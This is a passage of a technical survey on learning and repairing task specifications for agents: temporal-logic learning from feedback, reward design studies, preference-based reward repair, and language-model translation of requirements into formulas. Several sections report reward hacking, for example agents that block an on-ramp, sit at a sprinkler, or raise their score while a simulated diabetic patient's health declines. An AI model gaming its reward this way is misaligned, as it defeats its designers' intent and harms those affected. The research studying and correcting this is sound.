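The first test used a heating and cooling system whose true rule, G((hot ∧ occupied) → X AC), turns the air conditioning on one step after a room is both hot and occupied. The team corrupted the traces in four ways, and in three cases the program returned G(AC → occupied). This formula needs tightening because it accepts a system that never turns the air conditioning on, and loosening because it rejects one that cools an empty room, which the true rule allows. The team also helped the program by requiring the formula to mention occupancy and air conditioning.

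In a second test with six common patterns, the program recovered none of the formulas exactly. For example, it reduced G ¬x to ¬x, which applies only to the first step. An existing learner given the same hints returned identical formulas for three of the six patterns and was faster on two of them. The paper calls its results preliminary and says its formulas are generally closer to the truth than the existing learner's, but it does not measure closeness numerically.

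In *Teaching a Robot Tasks of Arbitrary Complexity via Human Feedback*, Wang, Trimbach and colleagues (2020) asked people to approve or disapprove each action as the robot took it. This feedback shows where a run goes wrong, which a label on the whole run does not. The program chooses actions that would be correct under about half of the remaining formulas. Because teachers make mistakes, a formula that conflicts with the feedback gets a strike instead of being eliminated, and the program selects the formula with the fewest strikes. People taught simple tasks first and combined them into longer ones, and more than half of the participants taught every task in the study. The method assumes that the robot already has a model of its surroundings.

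### From comparisons to an automaton

The Bradley-Terry model gives every run a hidden score, so it cannot represent a user who is unable to compare two runs. Rahmani and Fu (2025), in *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons*, let the user say that one run is better, that the two are equally good, or that they are incomparable. Their program learns a preference automaton, whose states have ranks instead of being accepting or rejecting. A run gets the rank of the state where it ends, and some pairs of ranks may have no order.

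One example is a bee robot in a garden. The best outcome is to pollinate tulips first and then another type of flower, and the worst is to pollinate nothing, only daisies, or only orchids. Pollinating only tulips and pollinating two types starting with daisies or orchids both fall in between, and the user does not rank these two outcomes against each other.

The program groups runs that the user considers equal and orders the groups by her answers. It then builds a tree of the runs and merges states, rejecting any merge that would contradict an answer. Suppose the delivery robot's user prefers the run {pickup}; {deliver} to the run {pickup}; {pickup}; {deliver}. If the program merged the state after one pickup with the state after two, a delivery would take both runs to the same final state and give them the same rank. This would contradict her answer, so the automaton needs separate states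 for one pickup and two.

If every pair of ranks has an order, the program can assign a number to each rank and give it as a reward at the end of the run, which turns the automaton into a reward machine. The comparisons determine only the order of these numbers, so someone has to choose the gaps between them. Those gaps determine whether the robot should accept a guaranteed middling result or gamble on the best one.

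Finding the smallest automaton that fits a set of comparisons is NP-complete. Rahmani and Fu prove that their faster algorithm still finds the correct automaton if the comparisons include enough informative pairs. In their tests, a program generated random runs and compared them without errors, according to the true bee-robot automaton. With 50 runs, each compared with a third of the others, the algorithm found the correct automaton in 1 of 10 trials. With 200 runs, each compared with half of the others, it succeeded in 9 of 10. The larger set requires at least 10,000 comparisons, which would take a person about 28 hours at ten seconds each. Rahmani and Fu plan to let the program choose its questions, which should reduce the number of comparisons needed.

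They also describe an earlier learner that did choose its questions, and asked for both labels and comparisons. It assumed that the user never prefers an unacceptable run to an acceptable one. Under this assumption, once comparisons have sorted the runs into ranks, one label per rank is enough to show which ranks are acceptable.

In *Human Feedback Guided Reinforcement Learning for Unknown Temporal Tasks*, a 2025 workshop poster, Smith and Wang infer a weighted finite automaton from pairwise preferences and use it to track progress and guide training. The automaton's transitions have numerical weights that combine into a value for the run. In a case study with real human feedback in Minigrid, a set of simulated grid worlds, agents learned tasks that they otherwise failed to learn.

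### Weights that cannot excuse a violation

Preference automata learn the task and its priorities together. Weighted signal temporal logic keeps the task fixed and learns only the priorities.

It builds on robustness, the margin by which a run satisfies a formula (positive) or violates it (negative). "And" takes the smallest robustness among its parts, and "or" takes the largest. "Always" takes the smallest robustness over time, and "eventually" takes the largest. "Not" reverses the sign.

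The weighted version multiplies each part's value by a positive weight before taking the smallest or largest. Suppose the delivery robot must keep clear of the shelves and arrive before a deadline. Run A passes 0.2 metres from a shelf and arrives 1.0 minute early. Run B passes 0.6 metres from a shelf and arrives 0.5 minutes early. Run C goes 0.1 metres into the forbidden zone and arrives three minutes early.

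| Run | Margins (clearance, time) | Score with weights (1, 1) | Score with weights (6, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.2, 1.0) | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| B | (0.6, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | (−0.1, 3.0) | −0.1 | −0.6 |

Equal weights favour B, and weights of 6 and 1 favour A. No positive weights can rank C above either of them. Multiplying by a positive number never changes a sign, so C's score stays negative and the other two stay positive. A user who prefers C for its speed therefore can't teach the robot to ignore the shelves.

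Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025), in *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, say that each weight measures the importance of its part of the formula. This interpretation needs care because, in the example, a user who chooses A over B cares more about time, yet the larger weight is on clearance. In an "and" formula, a large weight on a satisfied requirement raises that requirement's score, so the other requirement determines the overall score.

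### Finding the best weights

Karagulle and colleagues look for the weights that rank the most pairs in the same order as the user did. Earlier methods tried random weights or improved them gradually, with no guarantee of finding the best ones. The exact problem is hard because nested formulas multiply unknown weights together, so Karagulle and colleagues remove these products in two steps.

The program first prunes the parts that cannot determine the score, whatever their weights. If a run satisfies the formula, these are the parts with negative or zero margins. In one example, a signal must lie between 0 and 5 at some moment from time 3 to time 5, and its values at those times are −1, 4 and 2. The margins are −1, 1 and 2, so the program drops the first. If a run violates the formula, the program drops the parts with positive or zero margins.

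The remaining margins all have the same sign, so the program can take logarithms of their sizes. This turns weight × margin into log(weight) + log(margin). Logarithms preserve order, so the best weights stay the same. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, for which standard solvers can find a provably best answer, given enough time.

In the first experiment, a simulated robot had to visit one of two regions and then a third while avoiding an unsafe area. The team generated ten runs, grouped them into five pairs, and created three sets of preferences: an original set, a copy with one preference reversed, and a copy with all five reversed. Each set led to a visibly different path. The method therefore responds to small changes in the preferences, but the team did not ask users whether they liked the paths.

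The second experiment used finishing orders from Formula 1 races at Monza. The formula covered starting position, laps completed, lap times, pit stops and the gap to the car ahead. The program learned weights from the 2021, 2022 and 2024 races and predicted the order in 2025. The comparison method took the best of 10,000 random sets of weights, and the team averaged its results over 1,000 repetitions. Each figure is the percentage of pairs of cars in the right order.

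| Cars included | Solver, training races | Random weights, training races | Solver, 2025 | Random weights, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishers only | 92.9% | 86.7% | 81.7% | 82.5% |
| All cars | 85.3% | 81.2% | 85.3% | 78.8% |

The solver fits past races better, but its advantage on the new race is unclear. It did slightly worse for finishers, and its 6.5-point lead for all cars is smaller than the random method's standard deviation of 10.4 points. When the team removed lap times from the formula, the solver's accuracy for all cars fell from 90.2% in training to 64.7% in 2025, a sign of overfitting. The solver also had a four-hour limit, so it may not have found the best weights.

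Karagulle and colleagues acknowledge that the method requires someone who knows the domain and can write temporal logic, and that it needs careful tuning to avoid overfitting. The safety guarantee also covers only what the formula contains, so the weights cannot protect a flowerbed that the user left out.

### What each kind of guidance can change

| Guidance | Formula | Thresholds | Priorities |
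|---|---|---|---|
| Labels on runs | Yes, among the candidates searched | Only if candidates differ in their numbers | No |
| Demonstrations | Yes, among the candidates searched | As for labels, but with a bias towards strict limits | Only through how often the user shows each option |
| Comparisons, used to learn a preference automaton | Yes, but as a ranking with no line between acceptable and unacceptable | No | Yes |
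| Comparisons, used to learn weights | No | No | Yes |

Demonstrations can leave a rule's threshold unclear. Suppose a robot must stay within 10 metres of a router, but the user's demonstrations never go beyond 6 metres. Limits of 6, 10 and 30 metres all fit these demonstrations. A likelihood based on chance favours 6 metres, the strictest of the three, although the user may have had no reason to go further.

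Now suppose she prefers a run that strays to 12 metres over one that stays within 9. Their robustness values are −2 and 1, so no weights can reproduce her answer. The learner counts the pair as a failure and fits the others as well as it can. The failure means that either she overlooked the weak signal at 12 metres or the limit of 10 is wrong. A program could collect such pairs and ask her whether the 12-metre run is acceptable. If she says yes, the formula needs loosening, and learning more weights won't help.

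## How can human preferences repair a reward function?

Most designers correct a reward function by hand. They write the function, train an agent, watch what it does and adjust the numbers the function gives. A program can do part of this work by keeping the designer's function and learning a correction to it from the designer's comparisons between runs.

### How people write rewards

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 expert reinforcement learning practitioners, 92% of whom had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. The team then watched 30 people with training in the field, more than half of them PhD students, write reward functions for an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. Its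 goal is to spend as many of 200 steps as possible without hunger. The reward function has four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

A correct reward for this task gives 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise. All the available algorithms could learn from it, but 97% of the participants wrote something more elaborate. The correct policy was optimal under 83% of the submitted rewards when food and water were in adjacent corners, but under only 47% when they were in opposite corners.

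One participant ranked the four situations and gave −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for thirsty but not hungry, and 1 for neither. But a reinforcement learning agent maximises the sum of its rewards, and an agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking collects 0.3 on most steps. If it sets off for the food, it may become thirsty on the way and then lose 1 at every step back, so the best policy for this reward is to keep drinking and never eat. When choosing rewards, 83% of participants judged how good each situation was in isolation, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up.

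A reward can also suit one training set-up and fail in another. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions for this task and ranked the functions by how well the agents did. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking was almost uncorrelated with the old one (a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order). Participants ran into the same problem. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layout, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. It was easy to be counted among the 15, since each participant tried about four rewards and a single better result with any algorithm counted against the final choice.

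### The written reward as evidence

The participants' rewards worked more often in the easy layout than in the hard one. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues had already built a method on a similar idea in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). They assume that a person's reward function probably leads to good behaviour in the environment she had in mind, but may be meaningless elsewhere. Their program therefore treats the written reward as evidence about the true one.

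In their example, an engineer called Alice writes a reward for a robot that drives over dirt and grass to a target. She doesn't think of lava, and her training map has none. The score of a run is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of grass cells it crosses. Let w̃ be the weights Alice wrote, w* the true weights, and φ̃ the average feature counts of the runs that w̃ produces on the training map. The model is

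P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w* · φ̃),

where a larger β means more trust in Alice's skill. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible w*. No run on the training map touches lava, so every lava weight explains Alice's choice equally well. The program ends up with a good idea of what grass is worth and no idea about lava.

This uncertainty helps only if the planner takes it into account. Suppose each step subtracts 1 from the score. A short route takes 6 steps, two of them over lava, and a long route takes 10 steps over dirt. If lava might be worth −10, 0 or 10 per cell with equal probability, the short route scores −26, −6 or 14, which averages −6. The long route always scores −10, so a planner that maximises the average drives over the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead use a planner that compares worst cases, which takes the long route.

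In simulated grids, with no human participants, this planner reliably avoided lava in the simple cases where the robot could identify each terrain. It also helped when the robot had no lava sensor and received only 50 raw measurements per cell. It did less well when Alice's reward relied on a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target. The planner's caution also makes a robot avoid welcome surprises, such as a pot of gold.

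Inverse reward design cannot detect something a person overlooked in the environment she wrote the reward for. The garden robot's user, for example, forgot to mention a flowerbed on the direct route to the porch. If she wrote her reward for that garden, its highest-scoring runs cross the flowers, and the program treats those runs as evidence that crossing flowers is fine. In the study by Booth and colleagues, 17% of the rewards failed even in the easy layout.

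A person may also write the wrong reward because she is mistaken about the robot. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, trace some faulty rewards to users' false beliefs about the agent and to their limited ability to predict the behaviour a reward will produce. For example, a user who believes that the delivery robot cannot open the lab door has no reason to penalise entering the lab. Her reward would produce the behaviour she expects if she were right, but the robot can open the door and takes a shortcut through the lab. The method uses possible causes like this one to choose questions about what the user meant.

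### Marking bad behaviour and explaining it

*Inverse Reward Design* suggested asking the designer follow-up questions, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) developed this idea by asking her to choose between reward functions. Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues (2023) object in *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* that she then has to understand how each reward would affect the agent. Their method, ITERS, works in rounds and asks the user about behaviour instead.

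The program trains the agent for a while and shows the user the runs that score highest under the current reward. These runs are worth checking because an agent that exploits a fault in the reward gets high scores by doing so. The user marks a stretch of a run that she doesn't want and can explain her objection by pointing to a feature of the state, to the actions, or to a simple rule such as "more than five orders in a week". The program keeps whatever the explanation mentions and randomises everything else, which turns one marked stretch into many examples. A neural network learns from these examples to predict how often the user would mark a given stretch. In the next round, the agent receives the written reward minus a penalty that grows with this prediction.

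One test used a 5 × 5 grid in which the agent could step forward or turn. The written reward gave 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for each step forward, but nothing for turning. If the goal is four steps straight ahead, reaching it gives a total of −3, while turning on the spot forever gives 0, so the agent just turns. As feedback, the user marked four turns in a row and pointed to the turning actions. The resulting penalty has to be large enough to make endless turning worse than −3, and someone has to choose the setting that controls its size.

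The other tests were a motorway task in which the reward didn't penalise lane changes and a stock-keeping task in which it left out delivery costs. Gajcin and colleagues report that ITERS corrected the faulty reward in all three. A program supplied the marks and explanations, and each explanation identified exactly what was missing from the reward. A real user might mark the right stretch of a run but give the wrong reason, and ITERS would then generate many examples based on that reason.

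### A proxy plus a learned correction

A person who compares two runs doesn't have to locate the fault or explain it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use such comparisons in a method called Preference-Based Reward Repair, or PBRR. It keeps the person's proxy reward and adds a learned correction g:

r(s, a, s′) = r_proxy(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′).

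Any true reward can be written as the proxy reward plus a correction g(s, a, s′), where s is the current state, a is the action and s′ is the next state. A proxy may need changes at only a few transitions, in which case learning g should take fewer human answers than learning a whole reward function. However, g is a neural network, so nobody can check it by reading it, a problem discussed in a later section.

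PBRR also needs a reference policy, which is an existing way of doing the task, such as hand-written rules or a policy that imitates a few demonstrations.

1. The program trains a policy on the current reward, which in the first round is the unchanged proxy.
2. It samples k runs from this policy and k from the reference policy.
3. The person compares every run from one policy with every run from the other, which makes k² comparisons.
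4. The program fits a new g to all the answers so far, adds it to the original proxy, and returns to step 1.

Suppose run A comes from the trained policy and run B from the reference policy. The proxy gives A a return of 10 and B a return of 4, but the person prefers B. Under the Bradley-Terry model from the first section, the probability of preferring B is 1/(1 + e⁶), or 0.25%. If g lowers A's return by 8, the returns become 2 and 4, and the probability rises to 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88%.

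Raising B's return by 8 would have the same effect, since the model uses only the difference between returns. The comparison alone therefore cannot determine which run to correct. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues settle the matter with two extra terms in the loss, the quantity that the program minimises when it fits g:

L(g) = L_pref + λ₁L⁺ + λ₂L⁻.

L_pref is the standard preference loss, which is low when the corrected reward makes the person's answers probable. In the example, the correction reduces this pair's contribution to the loss from 6.0 to 0.13.

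L⁺ applies to the pairs that the original proxy ranked as the person did. It is the average of g(A)² + g(B)² over those pairs, where g(A) is the discounted sum of the corrections along run A. This term discourages changes to rewards that already give the right ranking. It assumes that a proxy that ranks two runs correctly also scores their transitions correctly, which may not be true.

L⁻ applies to the pairs that the proxy ranked wrongly, and it is the average of g² for the preferred run only. In the example, raising B by 8 gives L⁻ = 64 for this pair, while lowering A by 8 gives L⁻ = 0, so the program lowers A. This makes sense if the proxy typically errs by rewarding bad behaviour too much, as in most cases of reward hacking.

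The choice between lowering A and raising B affects what the agent tries next. In one test task, the agent should water all the tomatoes in a grid, but the reference policy waters only three. Without L⁺ and L⁻, the program learned to give high rewards to whatever the reference policy did. The agent then went to the same three tomatoes and didn't explore the rest of the grid. Lowering the reward for the agent's own mistakes instead leaves the proxy's reward for the other tomatoes unchanged.

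λ₁ and λ₂ each equal 10 divided by the number of pairs that the proxy ranked correctly, so they shrink as answers accumulate, and they are small from early on. For example, if the person has made 361 comparisons and the proxy ranked 180 of them correctly, raising B by 8 adds only about 0.02 to the loss through L⁻, whereas fitting the person's answer reduces the loss by 5.9. The extra terms therefore rarely override an answer, and mostly affect which correction is chosen among those that fit the answers equally well.

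### When the repair stops too early

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues construct a small case in which PBRR settles on a mediocre policy. Their case can be adapted to a delivery robot that can take one of four routes. The reference policy always takes the corridor.

| Route | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Lab | 10 | 0 |
| Yard | 8 | 7 |
| Corridor | 5 | 5 |
| Lift | 3 | 10 |

In the first round, the robot takes the lab route, the person prefers the corridor, and the program lowers the reward for the lab. In the second round, the robot takes the yard route and the person prefers it to the corridor. The proxy already ranked those two correctly, so the program does not change the reward. The robot keeps using the yard and never tries the lift, which is the best route.

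If the yard had been the best route, PBRR would have found it after one comparison. A method that compared random pairs of n routes would need n/2 comparisons on average to draw a pair that includes the lab. PBRR is therefore fast when the proxy is wrong only about the behaviour it favours, but it can get stuck when the proxy also undervalues the best behaviour.

### Four tasks with known faults

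Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR on four simulated tasks from an earlier benchmark for reward hacking.

| Task | Fault in the proxy | What the agent does | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting lockdown rules in a pandemic | Leaves out the political cost of lockdowns | Keeps strict rules when few people are infected | 6,241 |
| Giving insulin to a patient with diabetes | Puts the cost of treatment first | Saves money at the expense of the patient's health | 1,521 |
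| Controlling self-driving cars that join a motorway | Rewards average speed instead of short commutes | Blocks the on-ramp so that motorway traffic can go fast | 361 |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid | Counts tomatoes as watered when the agent is at a sprinkler | Goes to the sprinkler and stays there | 361 |

The team simulated the human answers to these comparisons because expert labels would have cost too much. A program sampled each answer from the Bradley-Terry model, using the benchmark's true reward. At ten seconds per comparison, a person would need about 17 hours to judge the 6,241 pairs in one round of the pandemic task. Ten seconds is optimistic for the insulin task, where each comparison involves two records of 1,920 steps. Real users might need fewer comparisons, because the 6,241 pairs come from only 158 runs, and a consistent ranking of those runs would imply an answer for every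 pair.

The team compared PBRR with five other methods:

- One optimises the unchanged proxy but penalises the agent for straying from the reference policy. It collects no comparisons.
- Another ignores the proxy and learns a whole reward function from comparisons, which is standard reinforcement learning from human feedback.
- A variant of that method adds the penalty for straying from the reference policy.
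- Residual reward modelling, by Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, also learns a correction to a given reward. It uses only the standard preference loss, and its correction network receives the given reward as an extra input.
- The last combines a correction like this with the penalty for straying.

After two rounds, PBRR did substantially better than all five in every task except traffic control, where it matched learning from scratch. By the end, it matched or beat all of them in all four tasks, and its policies also beat the reference policies. These results come from three random seeds. The team later ran six more for each method that uses comparisons, though for fewer rounds in all tasks but the tomato grid. They then dropped the two best and two worst of the nine results and averaged the rest. PBRR was significantly better than each of the other comparison-based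 methods in at least one round of every task except traffic control. With several rounds to choose from, a significant difference in one of them could more easily arise by chance. But none of the other methods was significantly better than PBRR in any round after the first comparisons, which is harder to explain by chance.

The tomato grid shows why learning from scratch did poorly. In the 1,800 comparisons, the better run often had more visits to tomatoes, so the program learned to reward every entry into a tomato's cell. The agent then stayed at one tomato and collected this reward repeatedly, although the true reward counts only the first visit.

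Residual reward modelling failed in the same grid for a different reason. Its first policy passed three tomatoes on the way to the sprinkler. Runs that watered more of these tomatoes were better, so the program raised the reward for that part of the grid. The next policy went there again and left the tomatoes in the other half dry. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that Cao and colleagues had good results with this method on robot arms because the given rewards in those tasks already led the robot some way towards the goal. Their paper is inconsistent about whether this baseline could also use runs from the reference policy. If it couldn't, part of PBRR's advantage comes from having those runs.

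Even with PBRR's loss, the two other methods that learn corrections were less efficient than PBRR, except in traffic control. PBRR with only the standard loss was less stable and ended with worse policies. Both PBRR's loss and its comparisons with a reference policy therefore contribute to its performance.

The reference policy doesn't have to be good. A randomly initialised neural network worked about as well as the default policy, apparently because the comparisons only need some contrast with the agent's current behaviour. But the proxy must contain some information about the task. PBRR did not reach near-optimal performance in the tomato grid when the proxy was a random network. It did work with proxies that undervalued good behaviour, including one that made the penalty for critical cases in the pandemic 20 times too small. In the tomato grid, though, a proxy of this kind took more comparisons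 to repair.

Errors in the answers matter more. The team made the simulated person's answers noisier by dividing every difference in return by a "temperature". A temperature of 1.1 had no visible effect in the tomato grid, but a temperature of 2 made the results worse. At that setting, the simulated person is right only 75% of the time on a pair it would normally judge correctly 90% of the time. Nobody has measured which setting is closer to real people on these tasks.

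The paper states that PBRR never uses privileged information. However, the team chose settings such as the learning rate and the size of the correction network using comparisons that included runs from a policy trained on the true reward. The methods that learn a reward from scratch were tuned the same way, so the tuning probably doesn't explain PBRR's lead. But a real user has no such policy and would have to choose these settings some other way.

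### Two theorems and what was tested

The theoretical results of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues concern two versions of PBRR, and only one of these is the version in the experiments above.

One result sets an upper limit on cumulative regret, the total return lost over T rounds compared with using the best policy from the start. This limit grows roughly in proportion to √T, so with 100 times as many rounds, the limit on average loss per round falls to about a tenth. It matches the limit for an earlier method of learning from comparisons, up to a constant factor. The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, returns that are linear in known features of a run, and answers that follow the Bradley-Terry model. It also covers a version of PBRR with an extra exploration step. When a comparison with the reference policy would give too little information, that version compares the two most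 uncertain policies among those that might still be the best. In the four-route example, this step could lead PBRR to try the lift. The four main experiments omitted this step because finding such policies is intractable in large tasks.

The team tested the version with exploration on three random environments with six states and three actions each. Over 50,000 rounds, regret grew more slowly than √T. To get this result, they had to use a much narrower margin of uncertainty than the theorem requires, because with the theorem's margin the program would never have ruled out any policy.

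The other result applies to PBRR without the extra exploration. If the trained policy is the same in two successive rounds, that policy does at least as well as the reference policy under the true reward. The proof starts from the fact that the person has already compared all the policy's runs with all the reference runs. The policy is optimal for the repaired reward, so each of its runs scores at least as high under that reward as any reference run. The repaired reward is consistent with all the person's answers, so she must rank the runs the same way. Every run of the trained policy is therefore at least as good as every reference run, which means the policy's average is at least as good as the reference policy's.

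Each step of this argument needs a strong assumption:

- The person never makes a mistake. A single wrong answer can make the repaired reward rank a bad run above a good one.
- She judges runs by regret, meaning how much worse the agent's actions were than the best ones available. A run of bad decisions that ends well by luck must therefore lose to a run of good decisions that ends badly.
- She compares every run that either policy could produce. In practice, she sees a sample. If a policy causes an accident once in 1,000 runs, there is a 98% chance that none of 19 sampled runs contains one.
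- The repaired reward fits all her answers, and training finds the best policy for it.

The good results in the four tasks are evidence from experiments, and the theorem doesn't guarantee them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write that this analysis covers the version they tested, and it does describe the same algorithm. But in the tests, the simulated answers were noisy and depended on total reward instead of regret, and the program compared only a sample of runs.

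The strength of the guarantee also depends on how good the reference policy is. When the reference is the randomly initialised network, the guarantee is only that the trained agent will do no worse than an untrained one.

### When a repaired reward stops working

To test whether the repaired rewards worked beyond the training runs that produced them, the team used them to train new policies from scratch with different random seeds. The new policies were near-optimal in the pandemic, insulin and traffic tasks. When the team trained them for longer than PBRR had, performance stayed the same or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually got worse in the insulin task.

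In the insulin task, the agent kept raising its score on the repaired reward while the simulated patient's health declined. This is reward hacking again, so the repaired reward must still have contained a fault. PBRR probably missed it because policies trained for the usual number of steps hadn't yet learned to exploit it, so no comparison showed the resulting behaviour.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend training new policies for the same number of steps as during the repair. This is practical advice, but it changes what "repaired" means, because a correct specification of the task would remain correct however long the agent trained. The insulin reward gives good results only with a certain amount of training, much as some rewards in Booth and colleagues' study worked only with a certain discount factor or algorithm. Someone who reused the insulin reward with a better algorithm might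 reach the fault sooner.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, reach a similar conclusion from theory. They call two reward functions hackable relative to a set of policies if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the expected return under one function and lower it under the other. They find that a proxy has to meet demanding standards to be safe to optimise, and they suggest treating learned rewards as aids to training a policy rather than as specifications. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that a reward repaired by PBRR is unhackable in this sense, under the assumptions listed above, but only for a set of two policies, the trained one and the reference. Longer training can produce a third policy, which the proof doesn't cover. A user who trains for longer would have to compare runs from that policy too, and repair the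 reward again if they turned out worse.

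## How does refinement work with language models?

People usually describe what they want in ordinary sentences. Roy and Huang let users give hints this way but assumed that something else would turn the sentences into formulas. A large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text that can follow written instructions, can do this. It can translate a task description into temporal logic or write a reward function as code, and revise either when a person objects. Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, and the specification is then often a set of software tests or a rubric, which is a list of written criteria.

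### How translations go wrong

Many translation errors concern scope, meaning how much of the formula an operator covers. Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ConformalNL2LTL*, found that misplaced parentheses caused most of the mistakes in their tests. For "Go to monument 3, take a picture and stay there", a model wrote

F(monument ∧ photo) ∧ G monument

instead of

F(monument ∧ photo ∧ G monument).

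In the first formula, "always" applies from the start of the run, so any robot that begins somewhere else violates the formula. In the second, "always" applies from the moment of the picture.

In *RESTL*, Fang, Jin and colleagues (2026) give examples of errors by a small model trained on pairs of sentences and formulas. One sentence required a car to brake if its rear radar detected an obstacle and it was in reverse gear. The model left out the gear, so its formula also requires braking when the car is driving forwards. Another sentence required the temperature to stay above 22°C for two hours, then rise above 30°C at some point in the next two. The model added a clause requiring it to stay above 30°C for the whole second period. Fang and colleagues classify this as redundancy, but the extra clause makes the formula stricter.

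Sometimes a sentence has more than one reasonable translation. For example, "first go to the kitchen, then go to the lab and stay there" doesn't say whether the robot may pass through the lab on its way to the kitchen. A strict reading forbids this and needs an extra clause such as ¬lab U kitchen, a pattern that Tumova and colleagues use for sequences. In *NeuroSTAR*, Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026) found that two common benchmarks consistently treat the looser reading as correct, although the word "first" arguably suggests the stricter one. The two readings led to different formulas in 31% of the pairs in these benchmarks. A translator can therefore score low for a sensible interpretation, or high for learning the habits of whoever wrote the answers. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) describes a method that keeps several scored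 formulas when a sentence is ambiguous, so that a later step can choose between them.

### Training a translator with four rewards

RESTL, Fang and colleagues' method, uses reinforcement learning to improve the translator itself. It starts with a language model already trained on sentences paired with reference formulas. The model generates several formulas for each sentence, and RESTL scores them on four measures.

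| Measure | How it scores a formula | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | The share of the basic conditions in the reference that also appear in the formula | 0.20 |
| Meaning | Turns the formula back into a sentence and measures its similarity to the original | 0.25 |
| Length | 1 minus the relative difference in length from the reference | 0.35 |
| Symbols | The longest sequence of symbols that the formula and the reference share, in order | 0.20 |

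For each measure, a separate reward model uses the Bradley-Terry model to learn which formula in a pair scored higher. The translator's reward is the weighted sum of the four reward models' outputs, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

Three of the measures compare the formula with the reference, so they mainly reward resemblance. If the translator writes "eventually" where the reference has "always", the facts and length are still exactly right, and all the symbols match except one. In that case, the reward models can learn only from the meaning and symbol measures. They can still learn to penalise the mistake heavily, because they learn from which formula scored higher, not from the size of the gap. The facts measure also doesn't penalise conditions that the reference lacks.

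Training raised the share of formulas that matched the reference symbol for symbol from 49.6% to 68.4% on one dataset and from 28.5% to 59.9% on another. The best earlier method reached 55.9% and 45.4%, respectively. In a sample of 100 formulas, operator errors fell from 39 to 15, and errors in basic facts fell from 19 to 6. On the first dataset, removing the symbol measure lowered accuracy the most, to 63.1%, and removing the length measure, which has the largest weight, lowered it the least.

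Exact matching counts an equivalent formula as wrong if it is written differently, and it favours a method that rewards shared symbols. Fang and colleagues therefore also asked five trained annotators to compare formulas without knowing which method had produced them. On the first dataset, the annotators preferred RESTL's formula in 59% of cases and the best earlier method's in 16%. The gain seems real, though the general-purpose models in the comparison are old.

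### Correcting a formula in plain words

A better translator cannot recover a requirement that the person never wrote down. In *Feedback Makes Perfect*, Ye and Yin (2026) argue that this limits any method that translates a sentence into a formula only once. In their tests, the best models translated about 89% of 500 requirements correctly on the first attempt, and a newer generation of models did no better. Their system translates each formula back into ordinary language, and the user accepts the result or types a correction, for up to ten rounds.

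One requirement was "The projector blackout blind must remain closed for the next 5 minutes." A small model translated it as F[0,300] closed, which the system rendered as "the blind is closed at some point within the next 300 seconds". The user objected that being closed for one instant wasn't enough. The model replaced F with G, and the user accepted the new formula. This correction tightened the formula, since a blind that stays closed for five minutes is also closed at some point during that time.

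The same model failed on a longer requirement. A robot had to stay still in a room for 15 minutes, pick up food in the next five, deliver it within two minutes, and keep its speed below 2 metres per second throughout. In its first formula, the model wrote 15 seconds instead of 15 minutes and left out the pickup, the delivery and the speed limit. It corrected the waiting time by the fourth round. The back-translation made the omissions obvious and the user kept restating the missing requirements, but the model produced the same formula in every later round.

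Ye and Yin tested seven models, including the five below. For the third column, another language model judged the formulas and wrote the corrections. For the last column, people did both for 40 requirements per model.

| Model | Correct at first attempt | Accepted after simulated corrections | Accepted by users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6.8% | 7.8% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.6% | 48.0% | 50.0% |
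| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.2% | 76.0% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 86.4% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 88.6% | 99.2% | 97.5% |

The corrections help because of the information they contain, and a second attempt alone helps little. When Ye and Yin replaced the corrections with a bare instruction to try again, Qwen2.5-3B reached 17.5%, about the same as its first attempt. Qwen3.8-Max reached 89.9%.

Experts checked 634 formulas that the automated process had accepted and found 629 correct. In the user study, people accepted a formula in 202 of 280 sessions, or 72%. Accepting a formula meant agreeing with its back-translation, which doesn't prove that the formula matches the user's intention.

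A program can perform part of this check before a person sees anything. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) describes a method that scores how well the back-translation matches the original request and withholds the formula if the score is too low. In one example, it withheld a formula that scored 95 out of 100 for its logic but only 40 for its time limits. *LTLGuard* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) uses automated reasoning to find contradictions among the formulas that small language models write, then has the models revise them. Both checks can catch a faulty translation, but they can't detect a requirement the user forgot to state, such as one about the flowerbed.

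### Letting translations disagree

A program can also look for errors by comparing several translations of the same text. Saha and colleagues' method works in a loop.

1. Several language models translate the text into LTLf formulas.
2. The program discards formulas with invalid syntax or unknown facts.
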